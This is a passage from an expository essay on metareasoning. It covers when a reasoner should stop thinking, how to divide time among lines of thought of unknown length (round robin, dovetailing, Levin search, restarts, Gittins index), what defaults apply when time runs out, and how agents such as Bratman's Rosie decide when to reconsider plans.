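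Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy, which can look any number of steps ahead as long as all of them concern the same option. In a test with 25 options of unknown quality, it did better than all the other policies they tried. Lowering the penalty for each computation eventually stopped helping the myopic policy, because it quickly reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

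### Answers that improve with time

Much thinking is useful before it finishes. Someone planning a delivery round can sketch a poor route in a minute and spend the rest of the morning shortening it. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an anytime algorithm, a term Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced in the 1980s. It has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer improves the longer it runs.

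Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, explain what a reasoner needs in order to stop an anytime algorithm at the right time. She needs to know how much an answer of a given quality is worth at a given time. In simple cases, this is the value of the answer minus a penalty for the time spent on it. She also needs a performance profile, a table of how likely the algorithm is to reach each level of quality after each amount of time. Programmers compile these tables from earlier runs on similar problems.

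With a performance profile, she can set a fixed time limit before starting. For each possible running time, she averages the value of the answers she might get, subtracts the value lost to delay, and picks the time with the highest total. According to Hansen and Zilberstein, this works well if she is fairly certain how fast the answer will improve and how urgently she will need it. If she is less certain, she can do better by monitoring progress and deciding along the way when to stop.

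Suppose a delivery firm's route planner costs 1 an hour to run. On half of all days it finds a saving of 6 in the first hour and nothing afterwards. On the other days it finds nothing for two hours and then a saving of 6 in the third. A fixed budget of one hour gives an average profit of 2, and a fixed budget of three hours gives 3. If the firm checks after the first hour and continues only when the planner has found nothing, it makes 5 on half the days and 3 on the rest, for an average of 4.

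A myopic monitoring rule would spoil this. After an hour without a saving, the firm would see that the next hour would bring none either and stop with a loss of 1. Averaged with the profit of 5 on easy days, this gives 2, less than the firm would get from a fixed budget of three hours. So adaptive stopping isn't always better than a fixed budget, because a short-sighted monitor can lose more by stopping early than it saves.

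Hansen and Zilberstein avoid the problem by working backwards. Their profile gives the chance of reaching each quality level from the current one, instead of from the start. The reasoner must stop at the last permitted moment, so the value of every possible answer at that moment is known. For the step before, she compares the value of stopping with the average value of what she would have a step later, and records the better choice. She repeats this back to the beginning to build a table of whether to stop at each combination of time and quality. She builds the table before the run starts, and during the run she only has to look up the entry. They also extend the method to the case in which checking on progress itself uses resources, so that the policy determines when to check as well as when to stop.

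Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the myopic rule is just as good under two conditions. Estimating the value of the next step must take negligible time, and once that value falls to zero or below, it must stay there. The second condition holds if improvements get smaller as the answer gets better and each extra hour of delay reduces the answer's value by at least as much as the hour before. They thought that many applications would meet these conditions.

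Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) remark in *Stop! Planner Time* that real algorithms rarely show smoothly diminishing returns. A robot's route planner may make no progress for a while, then improve suddenly when it finds a completely different way round the obstacles. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, measured how much utility can be lost as a result on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With between 50 and 90 cities, Hansen and Zilberstein's non-myopic method lost between 1.8% and 3.7% of the achievable utility, while the myopic version, which looks only one step ahead, lost between 34% and 57%.

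The gap was much smaller on two scheduling problems, where the myopic version scored about 12% and 4% below the non-myopic one. The loss from looking only one step ahead appears to depend on the shape of the improvement curve, and may also depend on how often the monitor checks. Svegliato and colleagues checked about every tenth of a second, and a step that short is more likely to show no improvement.

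### Fixed budgets and adaptive stopping

An adaptive rule, unlike a fixed budget, requires the reasoner to tell how good her current answer is, and often she can't. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the shortest tour may have length 100 in one travelling salesman problem and 250 in another. A tour of length 260 would be very poor in the first problem and nearly perfect in the second, but she can't tell which case she is in from the length alone. Budd and colleagues train a program to decide when a planner should stop, using indirect signs such as how many possibilities the planner has examined and how difficult the problem appears.

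The current quality of a solution may also not be enough to decide whether to continue. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, note that when two runs have reached the same quality, one that has improved steadily has better prospects than one that has stalled. They built a tree of past runs that takes the whole path into account, and tested it on truck routes and factory schedules. They report that it led to significantly better stopping decisions than simpler profiles. The choice of method mattered only when the penalty for computing was in a middle range, because every method kept going when there was no penalty and stopped immediately when the penalty was very high.

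Performance profiles are also slow to compile. Svegliato and colleagues say that a programmer must often first solve more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take weeks and may be impossible for the hardest ones. Their alternative uses only the current run, fitting a curve to its progress and projecting that curve forward. On the travelling salesman problems, the non-myopic version of this method lost at most 1.6%, less than the method that relied on a profile. The projection assumes that progress follows a familiar shape, as it generally did with their algorithms, but a line of thought that shows no progress until it succeeds would provide no curve to fit.

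Adaptive stopping has a further advantage when the reasoner can save unused time for later. Hay and colleagues modified a program that plays Go on a small board to stop simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and to save the remaining simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations allotted to each move, the modified program won 64% of its games against a standard version. Part of the gain came from another change, which improved how the program chose moves to simulate. Stopping early helped most with medium-sized allotments. With very few simulations, it led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little later.

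The coin-like example shows how much adaptive stopping can gain when nothing carries over. When each step costs 0.005, the best fixed budget is three simulations, which raises the reasoner's expected payoff by 0.025 after costs. The optimal adaptive policy raises it by 0.032, even though it takes more steps on average. It stops sooner when the early results agree and continues when they conflict. The myopic policy runs only one simulation and gains 0.023, slightly less than the fixed budget.

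In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) consider a similar example, in which someone must guess which of two possibilities is true from a series of imperfect signals, each of which takes a little effort to read. They argue that she will stop after a fixed number of signals and ignore the rest, and that this explains why people give too much weight to first impressions. A fixed number is right if she chooses it in advance. If she instead decides after each signal whether to read another, the problem has the same structure as the coin-like example, and conflicting signals can keep her reading past any number she might have chosen.

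Deciding after each signal whether to stop has its own disadvantage, because the conclusion can depend on the order of the evidence. For example, suppose five equally reliable witnesses testify before two jurors. The first witness suggests that the defendant is innocent, and the other four suggest that he is guilty. Each juror stops listening once one side leads by two. The first juror starts with a leaning towards innocence equal to one witness, so she stops after the first witness and acquits. The second starts with an equal leaning towards guilt. The first witness leaves him undecided, the next two persuade him, and he convicts. Both would have convicted if they had committed to hearing all five witnesses. Halpern and colleagues use this mechanism to explain belief polarization, in which people who receive the same evidence end up further apart.

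## How should time be divided among lines of unknown length?

A reasoner with several lines of thought can suspend one and return to it later, so she doesn't have to choose between finishing it and dropping it for good. Suppose she has three lines. The first needs 3 steps, the second never ends and the third needs 10 steps, but she doesn't know this. If she tries to finish each line before starting the next, she finishes the first at step 3 and never reaches the third, because she stays on the second forever. If she takes one step on each in turn, she finishes the first at step 7 and the third at step 23.

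Someone who knew the lengths would skip the endless line and finish the other two at steps 3 and 13. Taking turns is slower, but it lets the reasoner finish both despite the endless line. From step 24 onwards, she works only on the endless line, so to avoid wasting time she also needs a rule for when to give up.

### Taking turns

Computer scientists call this schedule round robin. It suits computers that serve many users at once when the running time of each user's program is unknown. Motwani, Phillips and Torng (1994), in *Nonclairvoyant scheduling*, compared schedulers that lack this information with an ideal one that has full information about its jobs in advance. To minimize the sum of all finishing times, the ideal scheduler runs the shortest job first. A scheduler's competitive ratio is the largest factor by which its sum can exceed the ideal scheduler's.

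For n lines that are all available at the start, round robin has a competitive ratio of 2n/(n + 1), which is 1.5 for three lines and stays below 2 for any number of lines. *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2026) reports that no deterministic rule can do better.

This is because round robin, with very short turns, doubles the waiting between each pair of lines and leaves the work on each line unchanged. The ideal scheduler runs the shorter line of a pair first, so the longer one waits for the whole of the shorter one, and the shorter one doesn't wait for the longer one at all. Under round robin the longer line waits just as long, but the shorter line also waits for a time equal to its own length, because both lines have had the same number of turns when it finishes. The loss is greatest when all the lengths are equal. Under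 round robin, three lines of 10 hours each all finish at about hour 30, so their finishing times sum to 90, while running them one after another gives 10 + 20 + 30 = 60.

This guarantee assumes that every line ends, because a single endless line makes the sum infinite under any schedule. If the sum includes only the lines that finish, each endless line under round robin delays each finishing line by the finishing line's own length. With one endless line and very short turns, the sum is exactly twice the ideal. (In the opening example it is 30 against 16, slightly less than twice, because the turns are whole steps.) With nine endless lines and one that finishes, the one that finishes takes ten times as long as it would alone, so round robin protects well against endless lines only when there are few of them.

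A reasoner who is not allowed to switch between lines is much worse off. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) points out that no rule can then offer a useful guarantee, because a short line can always get stuck behind a very long one.

Often the reasoner has some idea how long each line will take. If she starts with the line she expects to be shortest, she matches the ideal scheduler when her predictions are right, but she may do very badly when they are wrong. Li and colleagues showed that when there are very many lines, any deterministic rule that stays within 1% of the ideal sum under perfect predictions can produce at least ten times that sum under bad ones. Their own algorithm limits the sum to about 10.6 times the ideal. Round robin ignores the predictions and always stays below twice the ideal, so a reasoner should aim to be within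 1% only if she has good evidence that her estimates are accurate.

### The cost of switching

Round robin's guarantee also leaves out the time it takes to switch between lines. A computer has to reload its data, and a person has to remember where she was. If remembering takes her five minutes and she then works for five minutes before switching again, she loses half her time.

Blue, Im and Lindermayr (2026) argue in *Learning-Augmented Online Scheduling with Parsimonious Preemption* that round robin interrupts far too often to be practical. They build on an older rule called multi-level feedback, which gives every line a small allowance of time at first. A line that uses up its allowance moves to the back of a queue of lines with a larger one, and the reasoner always works on the queue with the smallest allowances. If a line's total allowance doubles at each move, she interrupts a line of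 1,000 steps at most 9 times, compared with up to 999 under round robin. The sum of finishing times can then be up to 4 times the ideal. If the total grows by only 10% at each move, that limit falls to 2.2 times the ideal, but she may interrupt the same line 72 times.

Doubling greatly reduces switching time for the person who needs five minutes to resume a line of thought. Suppose a line needs 160 minutes of thought. If she works in five-minute turns, she spends another 160 minutes on switching. If she instead stops when her total time on the line reaches 5 minutes, then 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, she takes six turns and spends 30 minutes on switching.

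She can't safely interrupt much less often than this. Blue and colleagues show that if the number of interruptions grows more slowly than the logarithm of a line's length, the competitive ratio rises in proportion to the number of lines. Predictions help because she can start a line with an allowance that matches its predicted length. If she predicts 100 steps and the line needs 800, she interrupts it about three extra times. Overestimates do more harm, because a line she wrongly expects to be long may wait behind lines that really are long. Blue and colleagues therefore scale the predictions down.

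### Infinitely many lines

A reasoner who is looking for a proof may have infinitely many candidates to consider. Round robin then fails because the first round never ends. Dovetailing solves this by adding one line per round. The reasoner takes a step on line 1, then a step each on lines 1 and 2, then on lines 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Every line gets as many steps as it needs, so every line that can finish does. If no other line ends first, a 10-step line in fifth place finishes at step 96. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the reasoner never learns from dovetailing that an unfinished line will stay unfinished.

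Each line's share of time shrinks as more lines join, so a million-step line in fifth place finishes after about 500 billion steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a schedule with constant shares, which runs the lines in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Line 1 gets every second step, line 2 gets half of what remains, and line 5 gets one step in 32. A 10-step line in fifth place now doesn't finish until step 304, but a million-step line there finishes after about 32 million steps. Lines far down the list run very rarely under this schedule, and the fiftieth gets only one step in about 10^15.

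Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives shorter programs more time. A program of l bits gets a share 2^−l of the total, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of it. If that program needs 1,000 steps to find and check an answer, the search finds an answer within about a million steps. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

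Levin search has to check each answer, because a program can print anything. It therefore suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. For these problems it is as fast as the best program, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But for a program of 100 bits, that factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, considers the method unusable in this form.

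*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that works in phases, repeating the whole search each time with a larger time limit. The last phase takes roughly half the total time, so the search takes only about twice as long as that phase alone. This version also allows any prior probability in place of 2^−l, so a reasoner can give the most time to the lines she thinks are most likely to succeed.

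Shares proportional to probability do not minimize the average wait, though. Suppose that exactly one of two lines will finish, that it would take an hour alone, and that the odds are 90% to 10%. A reasoner who splits her time 90 to 10 waits 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 hours on average, the same as with equal shares. If she splits it 75 to 25, she waits 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 hours. The best fixed shares in such cases are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. Proportional shares do, however, limit the delay for each line, since a line with probability P takes at most 1/P times as long as it would alone.

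A reasoner can also divide her time between using a method and looking for a better one. Hutter's 2002 algorithm spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, 10% calculating those time limits, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. For large problems it takes at most about five times as long as any program with a proven time limit that is quick to calculate. But it has a start-up time that doubles with each additional bit in the proof's length, and Hutter calls the bounds on such times "tremendous".

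### Starting again

Sometimes the reasoner does better to throw away her work on a line and start again. Many search programs make random choices, such as which possibility to try first, and an unlucky early choice can leave them exploring a hopeless region for a very long time. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, studied how long such searches take and found that heavy-tailed distributions with an infinite mean and variance fitted best. With such a distribution, the next run may take far longer than all the runs timed so far, however many there are, so the average never settles.

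Gomes and colleagues also showed that random restarts effectively remove the heavy tail. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) explains that restarts work because a noticeable fraction of runs on harder problems succeed quickly. A program that restarts often gets many chances at a quick run and never stays long in a bad one.

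The gain from restarting can be very large. Suppose that a run has probability 1/(1 + t) of lasting more than t hours, one of the two assumptions used earlier for lines that finish. Its mean length is infinite, but someone who starts again after every hour without success finishes in 1.39 hours on average. If running times are exponentially distributed, restarting gains nothing, because a new run is just as likely to finish in the next minute as the old one. Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts are useful for algorithms with long-tailed running times, which means that a run that has already lasted long enough is almost certain to last another hour.

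Starting over also takes time. If it took none, then under the 1/(1 + t) assumption the reasoner should restart as often as possible, since a run is most likely to finish at its beginning. If each start takes six minutes of preparation, she does best to restart about every half hour, and finishes in about 1.5 hours on average.

The best time to abandon a run and restart depends on the distribution of run times, which is usually unknown. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a sequence of run lengths that works without this knowledge: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on. A run of twice the length follows every two runs of a given length. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets the same total time.

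*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which uses restarts to speed up route planning for robots, states that if the best strategy for a known distribution takes time T on average, the sequence takes at most a constant times T log T. No strategy designed without knowing the distribution can improve on this in the worst case. The logarithm arises because the run length doubles about log T times between 1 and T, and the sequence spends equal time on each length. For example, suppose that each run has a 10% chance of finishing in exactly one minute and otherwise never finishes. Restarting every minute takes 10 minutes on average, while following the sequence, with lengths in minutes, takes about 17.

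All this works only if a new run can go differently from the last. A person who returns to an abandoned problem with the same ideas in the same order will get stuck in the same place.

### Which line to work on next

Restarting helps when the hazard rate (the chance per hour that an unfinished run will finish in the next moment) falls as the run goes on. The hazard rate also determines which of several lines a reasoner should work on. Queueing theorists have studied the case in which all the lengths come from the same known distribution. If the hazard rate falls as a line gets more time, she should always work on the line that has had the least time, a rule called least attained service. If it rises, she should finish the line she has begun before starting another.

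Under the 1/(1 + t) assumption, for instance, the hazard rate is 1 per hour for a new line and 0.25 for one that has already had three hours. The next minute is four times as likely to produce an answer if she spends it on the new line. But suppose she has two proofs that each take exactly three hours. If she does one after the other, she finishes at hours 3 and 6. If she alternates in short turns, she finishes both at about hour 6, so she gains nothing by switching.

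Lines that are sure to finish after an exponentially distributed time have a constant hazard rate, which gives no reason to prefer one to another. If the lines may never finish, the rate falls as work on them continues, as in the earlier example. A reasoner who fears that some of her lines are endless therefore has a reason to favour the ones she has worked on least.

This rule can leave old questions unanswered for ever if new ones keep arriving, since each new line goes ahead of all the others. Constant guarantees also disappear when lines arrive over time. In *Non-clairvoyant scheduling to minimize the average flow time*, Becchetti and Leonardi (2004) measured a randomized form of multi-level feedback by the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. On a single machine, its competitive ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs, and no other rule for jobs of unknown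 length can avoid this growth.

When lines have different distributions, the reasoner can compare them by their Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins. To calculate a line's index, she considers working on it for some further stretch of time and divides the chance that it finishes within the stretch by the average time she would spend, which is less than the full stretch because the line may finish early. The index is the highest ratio that any stretch gives. She works on the line with the highest index. If some answers are worth more than others, she first multiplies each line's index by the value of its answer.

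Suppose she has a routine proof that takes exactly three hours and a long shot that has an even chance of finishing at all. If the long shot finishes, its length is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. The proof's index is 1/3 per hour, because less than three hours of work on it produces nothing. The long shot's index starts at 1/2, so she begins there. Its index falls as she works and reaches 1/3 after 42 minutes, when she switches to the proof. The proof's index rises as it nears completion, so she finishes it without a break and then returns to the long shot. A rule based only on the current hazard rate would never start the proof.

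Gittins proved his theorem in 1979 for bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. As Hay and colleagues state it, the theorem requires that the machines' rewards are independent and that future rewards lose value at a constant rate. The gambler can then calculate each machine's score without looking at the others, so adding more machines doesn't make the existing scores harder to calculate.

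The index does not account for time spent switching between lines. If two new lines have hazard rates that are falling in the same way, a minute's work on one puts the other ahead, so she would switch constantly. If switching takes time, she should stay with a line until its score has fallen well below the other's.

### Several problems and one deadline

The lines discussed so far are worth nothing until they finish. Anytime algorithms instead give answers that improve as they run. Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean used the term deliberation scheduling for dividing a limited time among several such algorithms.

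Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper that delivers in three cities. Orders arrive by midnight, and the drivers in each city need their routes by five in the morning. The company has a standard route for each city and a program that can improve it, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city and none on the first two.

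Such jumps can't happen if each further hour on a problem brings less than the one before. The company can then find the best division by giving each hour to the city where it saves the most. But progress is often less smooth, and Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing the time is then an NP-complete problem, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

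This result matters little for the newspaper, because there are only 28 ways to divide six whole hours among three cities. But with many problems and fine divisions of time, finding the best schedule may take longer than the schedule saves. Conitzer and Sandholm assumed that the company can predict every saving perfectly, so better forecasts would not remove the difficulty.

### Lines that serve the same decision

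The newspaper benefits from its work on every city, but when lines of thought concern rival options, the reasoner will use only one option, and what she should examine next depends on what she knows about the others. In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. The first site has a 1/8 probability of holding gold, worth 5. The second has a 1/2 probability of holding silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1/2 probability of holding copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The tests for gold and copper take 2 units of time each, and the test for silver takes 3. Only the gold test is sometimes wrong.

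With 5 units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper could no longer change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. So the result at one site determines which of the other two the robot should test next, although the sites are independent.

Hay and colleagues use a smaller example to show that no Gittins-style score can always give the right order. A reasoner has three options. A risky one is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steady one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback has a known value. She can find out exactly what the risky option is worth, the steady one, or both, and each one she investigates lowers her final total by 0.2.

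If the fallback is worth 0, she should examine the risky option first. This gives her 1.05 on average, after costs, compared with 1.01 if she starts with the steady option and 1 if she takes the steady option without examining it. If the fallback is worth 1, she should start with the steady option, which gives her 1.20 instead of 1.14. A better fallback makes it more useful to discover that the steady option is poor, because she then has something decent to take instead.

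A score that depended only on what the reasoner knows about each option would rank the risky and steady options in the same order in both cases, since neither option has changed. The Gittins theorem doesn't apply because she collects one reward at the end, from the option she chooses, rather than a reward from each line she works on. The value of examining an option therefore depends on what she would choose otherwise.

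## What should a reasoner do when the time runs out?

A reasoner who stops before reaching a conclusion still has to do something, even if she only carries on as before. Her time-out default is the belief or action she falls back on. A cap on her thinking is incomplete unless it specifies this default.

Suppose a software firm plans to launch a product on Friday. On Wednesday an engineer suspects a fault that could corrupt customers' records, and the manager allows until Thursday evening to investigate. By then nobody has confirmed the fault or ruled it out, and the manager puts the chance that it is real at 10%. Launching on time is worth 20 if there is no fault and −300 if there is one, while postponing is worth 0. If the manager acts on his current best estimate, he postpones, because launching has an expected utility of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12. If his default is to keep to the existing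 plan, he launches, even though the time limit and the evidence are the same.

If the 10% estimate is right, launching is a mistake. Launching would be the better choice if the chance of a fault were below 6.25%, the point at which launching and postponing are worth the same. A firm that gets many such alarms and finds that only one in a hundred is real could therefore launch by default, without estimating the chance each time.

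### Four defaults

Most theories of when to stop thinking assume that the reasoner acts on her current best estimate when she stops. This default uses everything she has learned, including the fact that she has not finished. It works badly when the estimate never settles. In the earlier example of an infinite sum whose running total alternates between −1 and 0, her answer depends on whether she stops after an odd or even number of terms.

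Keeping to the existing plan avoids this problem and helps people who have arranged their own work around it. But the result depends on what the reasoner happened to plan first. If the software firm had planned to launch a month later, the same default would lead it to wait. The default also applies to beliefs. *How Much Thought* (jimrandomh, 2009), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, treats thinking time as a budget and recommends cutoff points for minor questions. In a comment on the essay, a reader called gjm argues that a person may be rational to leave a mistaken political or religious opinion alone if it would take great effort to change and has little effect on her life. Another reader replies that people who fear a belief is irrational may tell themselves it doesn't matter to avoid thinking about it.

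A third default is to treat a claim as false until someone proves it. The manager would then launch if the claim is "there is a fault" and postpone if the claim is "the product is safe", so he must first decide which side has to prove its case. Criminal courts do this by presuming innocence, partly because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. Without such a reason, the default can go against the evidence. In Horvitz and Klein's experiments, for instance, someone who treated a conclusion as false because the search for a counterexample was unfinished at the 40% mark would have been wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

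The reasoner can also set the question aside and state a condition for reopening it. She keeps her work and commits to no belief, but she still has to decide what to do in the meantime. The manager could launch, and reopen the question if a customer reports missing records, or postpone, and reopen it if the engineer fails to reproduce the fault in a week of tests. A good condition is one she can notice without resuming the line of thought, and early enough to act on it. A customer's report may come only after the fault has destroyed thousands of records.

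### Filtering before thinking begins

An existing plan can also keep a reasoner from starting lines of thought that she would later have to cut off. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an artificial agent around this idea, which comes from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action. Bratman holds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, according to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

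In the design, a compatibility filter first checks every new option against the agent's plan. If the agent plans to attend a meeting at one o'clock, the filter rejects a lunch across town at the same hour, and the agent never weighs the lunch against the meeting. Options that pass the filter go on to deliberation. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't.

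A second mechanism, the filter override, keeps the agent from following its plans blindly. It lists conditions, such as a threat to the agent's safety or a large saving. If a rejected option meets one of them, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and weighs the option against it. The agent may still decide to keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible results with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't.

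| What Rosie finds | Rosie's response | Effect of reconsidering | Was the response worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Cautious | Rosie finds a much cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Cautious | Rosie finds a slightly better repair, but loses more in time | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Cautious | Rosie keeps its plan | No |
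| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Bold | Rosie would have kept its plan | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two is easy | Bold | Rosie would have gained more than it spent | No |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would delay important work | Bold | Rosie would have gained less than it spent | Yes |

In the last case Rosie installs the inferior tube and is still right to do so. No override can avoid all three kinds of mistake in the table. If an override opened a question only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could make the change whenever the override operated, without deliberating. A designer can only choose which mistakes to make less often. When tubes are expensive, Rosie should usually reconsider replacing one if it finds an alternative. When two tubes are nearly the same,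 it should usually ignore the difference. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could also adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles while holes appear and disappear. They compared three kinds of agent. A cautious agent reconsidered its goal at every clock tick, a bold one only after achieving its current goal, and an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks.

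Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, reports that the bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly and the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. In a slow world, an agent that stops to reconsider usually finds that nothing has changed. In a fast one, a bold agent may keep walking towards a hole that has already gone. (Cariani would prefer to call these agents stubborn, since people may associate boldness with changing one's plans.)

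In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more points for tiles that matched a hole's shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agents could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

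The advantage of commitment grew as the world changed faster, then peaked and shrank. Pollack's explanation is that more options arise in a faster world, so the filter saves more thinking, but each missed opportunity also matters more because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks.

Her results don't show the reversal that Cariani describes, in which cautious agents overtake bold ones. This may be because Pollack's agents filtered their options, while Kinny and Georgeff's reconsidered on a timer. The two Tileworlds also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the experiments which difference mattered.

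Frequent reconsideration looks better when thinking takes little time or computation. *PilotRL* (2025) tested a language model that carries out instructions in a simulated environment, and reports that its success rate dropped by 14.96% when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. The model also took an average of 24.5 steps to finish when it updated every five steps, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two. But these figures don't include the time or computation spent on planning, and the researchers had developed the model to update at every step, which may have favoured that setting.

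### When to reopen a question

A timer is a crude condition for reopening a question, because it goes off regardless of what has happened since the agent last thought about it. Cariani argues that reconsideration should depend on changes in the agent or its surroundings. In the original Tileworld experiments, the override made the agent reconsider when a new hole was worth more points than the current target by at least a chosen margin. Cariani objects that this condition is too specific to the Tileworld, and that it fails even there if the agent's aim changes. Suppose an agent needs ten more points to reach a target score and is walking to a distant hole worth fifty. If a hole worth ten appeared right beside the agent, filling it would let the agent finish much sooner, but the override would not be triggered because the new hole is worth less.

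Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would solve this problem but take nearly as much effort as deliberating. Cariani therefore proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort, such as the distance to the new hole in the example. The proposal has a weakness when the options come from other people, since the size of a promised reward is also easy to assess and anyone can promise a large one.

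Recent AI agents use both vague and precise conditions for replanning. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) instructs a language model to make a new plan if it has none or if its current plan is outdated or needs changes. The model therefore keeps its existing plan by default, but it has to think to judge whether the plan is outdated. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses signals of a robot's progress to trigger replanning. Asking a supervising model for an assessment every five steps took an average of between 57 and 110 requests per task, while using progress signals took an average of 2 or fewer. After replanning, the robot completed the task between 34% and 61% of the time, depending on which model controlled it.

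### How caps go wrong

Any cap will sometimes stop a line of thought just before it would have finished. In the earlier example, where a line had an even chance of finishing and durations were exponentially distributed, the best time to stop was after about 2.2 hours. About one in 65 of the lines still running then would finish within the next ten minutes. A reasoner who later learns that hers was one of them will regret stopping, but that doesn't show that the cap was too short. Allowing herself ten more minutes every time the cap runs out would be the same as having no cap.

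A reasoner whose time has run out has a better reason to continue if she knows that little work is left. She could allow herself an extension only if she sees a sign of progress that she specified in advance, such as having completed all but one of the cases in a proof.

A reasoner can also evade a cap by restarting the same question under a new name. For example, she may use up an hour on "should I change jobs?" and then start another on "am I happy where I am?" She loses time and ignores the evidence from her earlier failures. If she keeps returning to the line of thought in the previous example and assumes an even chance of success each time, she will still put her chance at 50% after four hours, when it should be under 2%. To prevent this, she can apply the cap to the decision the answer affects, count all the time she has already spent on that decision, and require new information before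 reopening it.

An agent that follows the rule "if the answer is out of date, think again" can get stuck in a similar way. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) considers agents that plan routes through changing surroundings, where each plan is valid only for a limited time. If planning takes longer than that, the agent has to start again, and it may never leave its starting point. On three test maps, planning took longer than the plan stayed valid in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases, even though it took only milliseconds. The paper proposes planning in advance for every possible starting time, so that almost no planning remains when the agent needs to move.

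Splitting a question into parts is another way to gain time. With a cap of ten minutes per question, a family that divides "where should we go on holiday?" into twelve smaller questions can discuss it for two hours. Splitting also defeats a rule that gives each question equal turns. If two questions share a day equally and someone divides one into nine parts, those parts get nine of every ten turns.

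A cap on each line of thought is therefore undefined until the reasoner knows what counts as one line. Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes George Miller's finding that short-term memory holds about seven items, where an item can be a group of things that belong together. The words in "yellow dog", "red apples", "catching frisbees" and "city park" are eight items if a person remembers each word separately, but only four if she remembers them as pairs.

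The reasoner can avoid much of the problem by giving the whole decision a fixed time budget and dividing it among the parts. Levin search divides its time this way. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so replacing one program with two that are each one bit longer gains no extra time. She must still determine where one decision ends and another begins, but she can limit her total thinking time for the day, and that limit doesn't depend on how she counts decisions. Splitting a question is still useful when it makes the work easier.

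Splitting can also change the answer when the default is to treat unproven claims as false. Suppose the software has ten components, each with an independent 5% chance of a fault. If the manager investigates them one at a time, runs out of time on each, and so assumes that each has no fault, he will conclude that the product has no faults, even though the chance that it has at least one is about 40%.

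### Buridan's ass and strict deadlines

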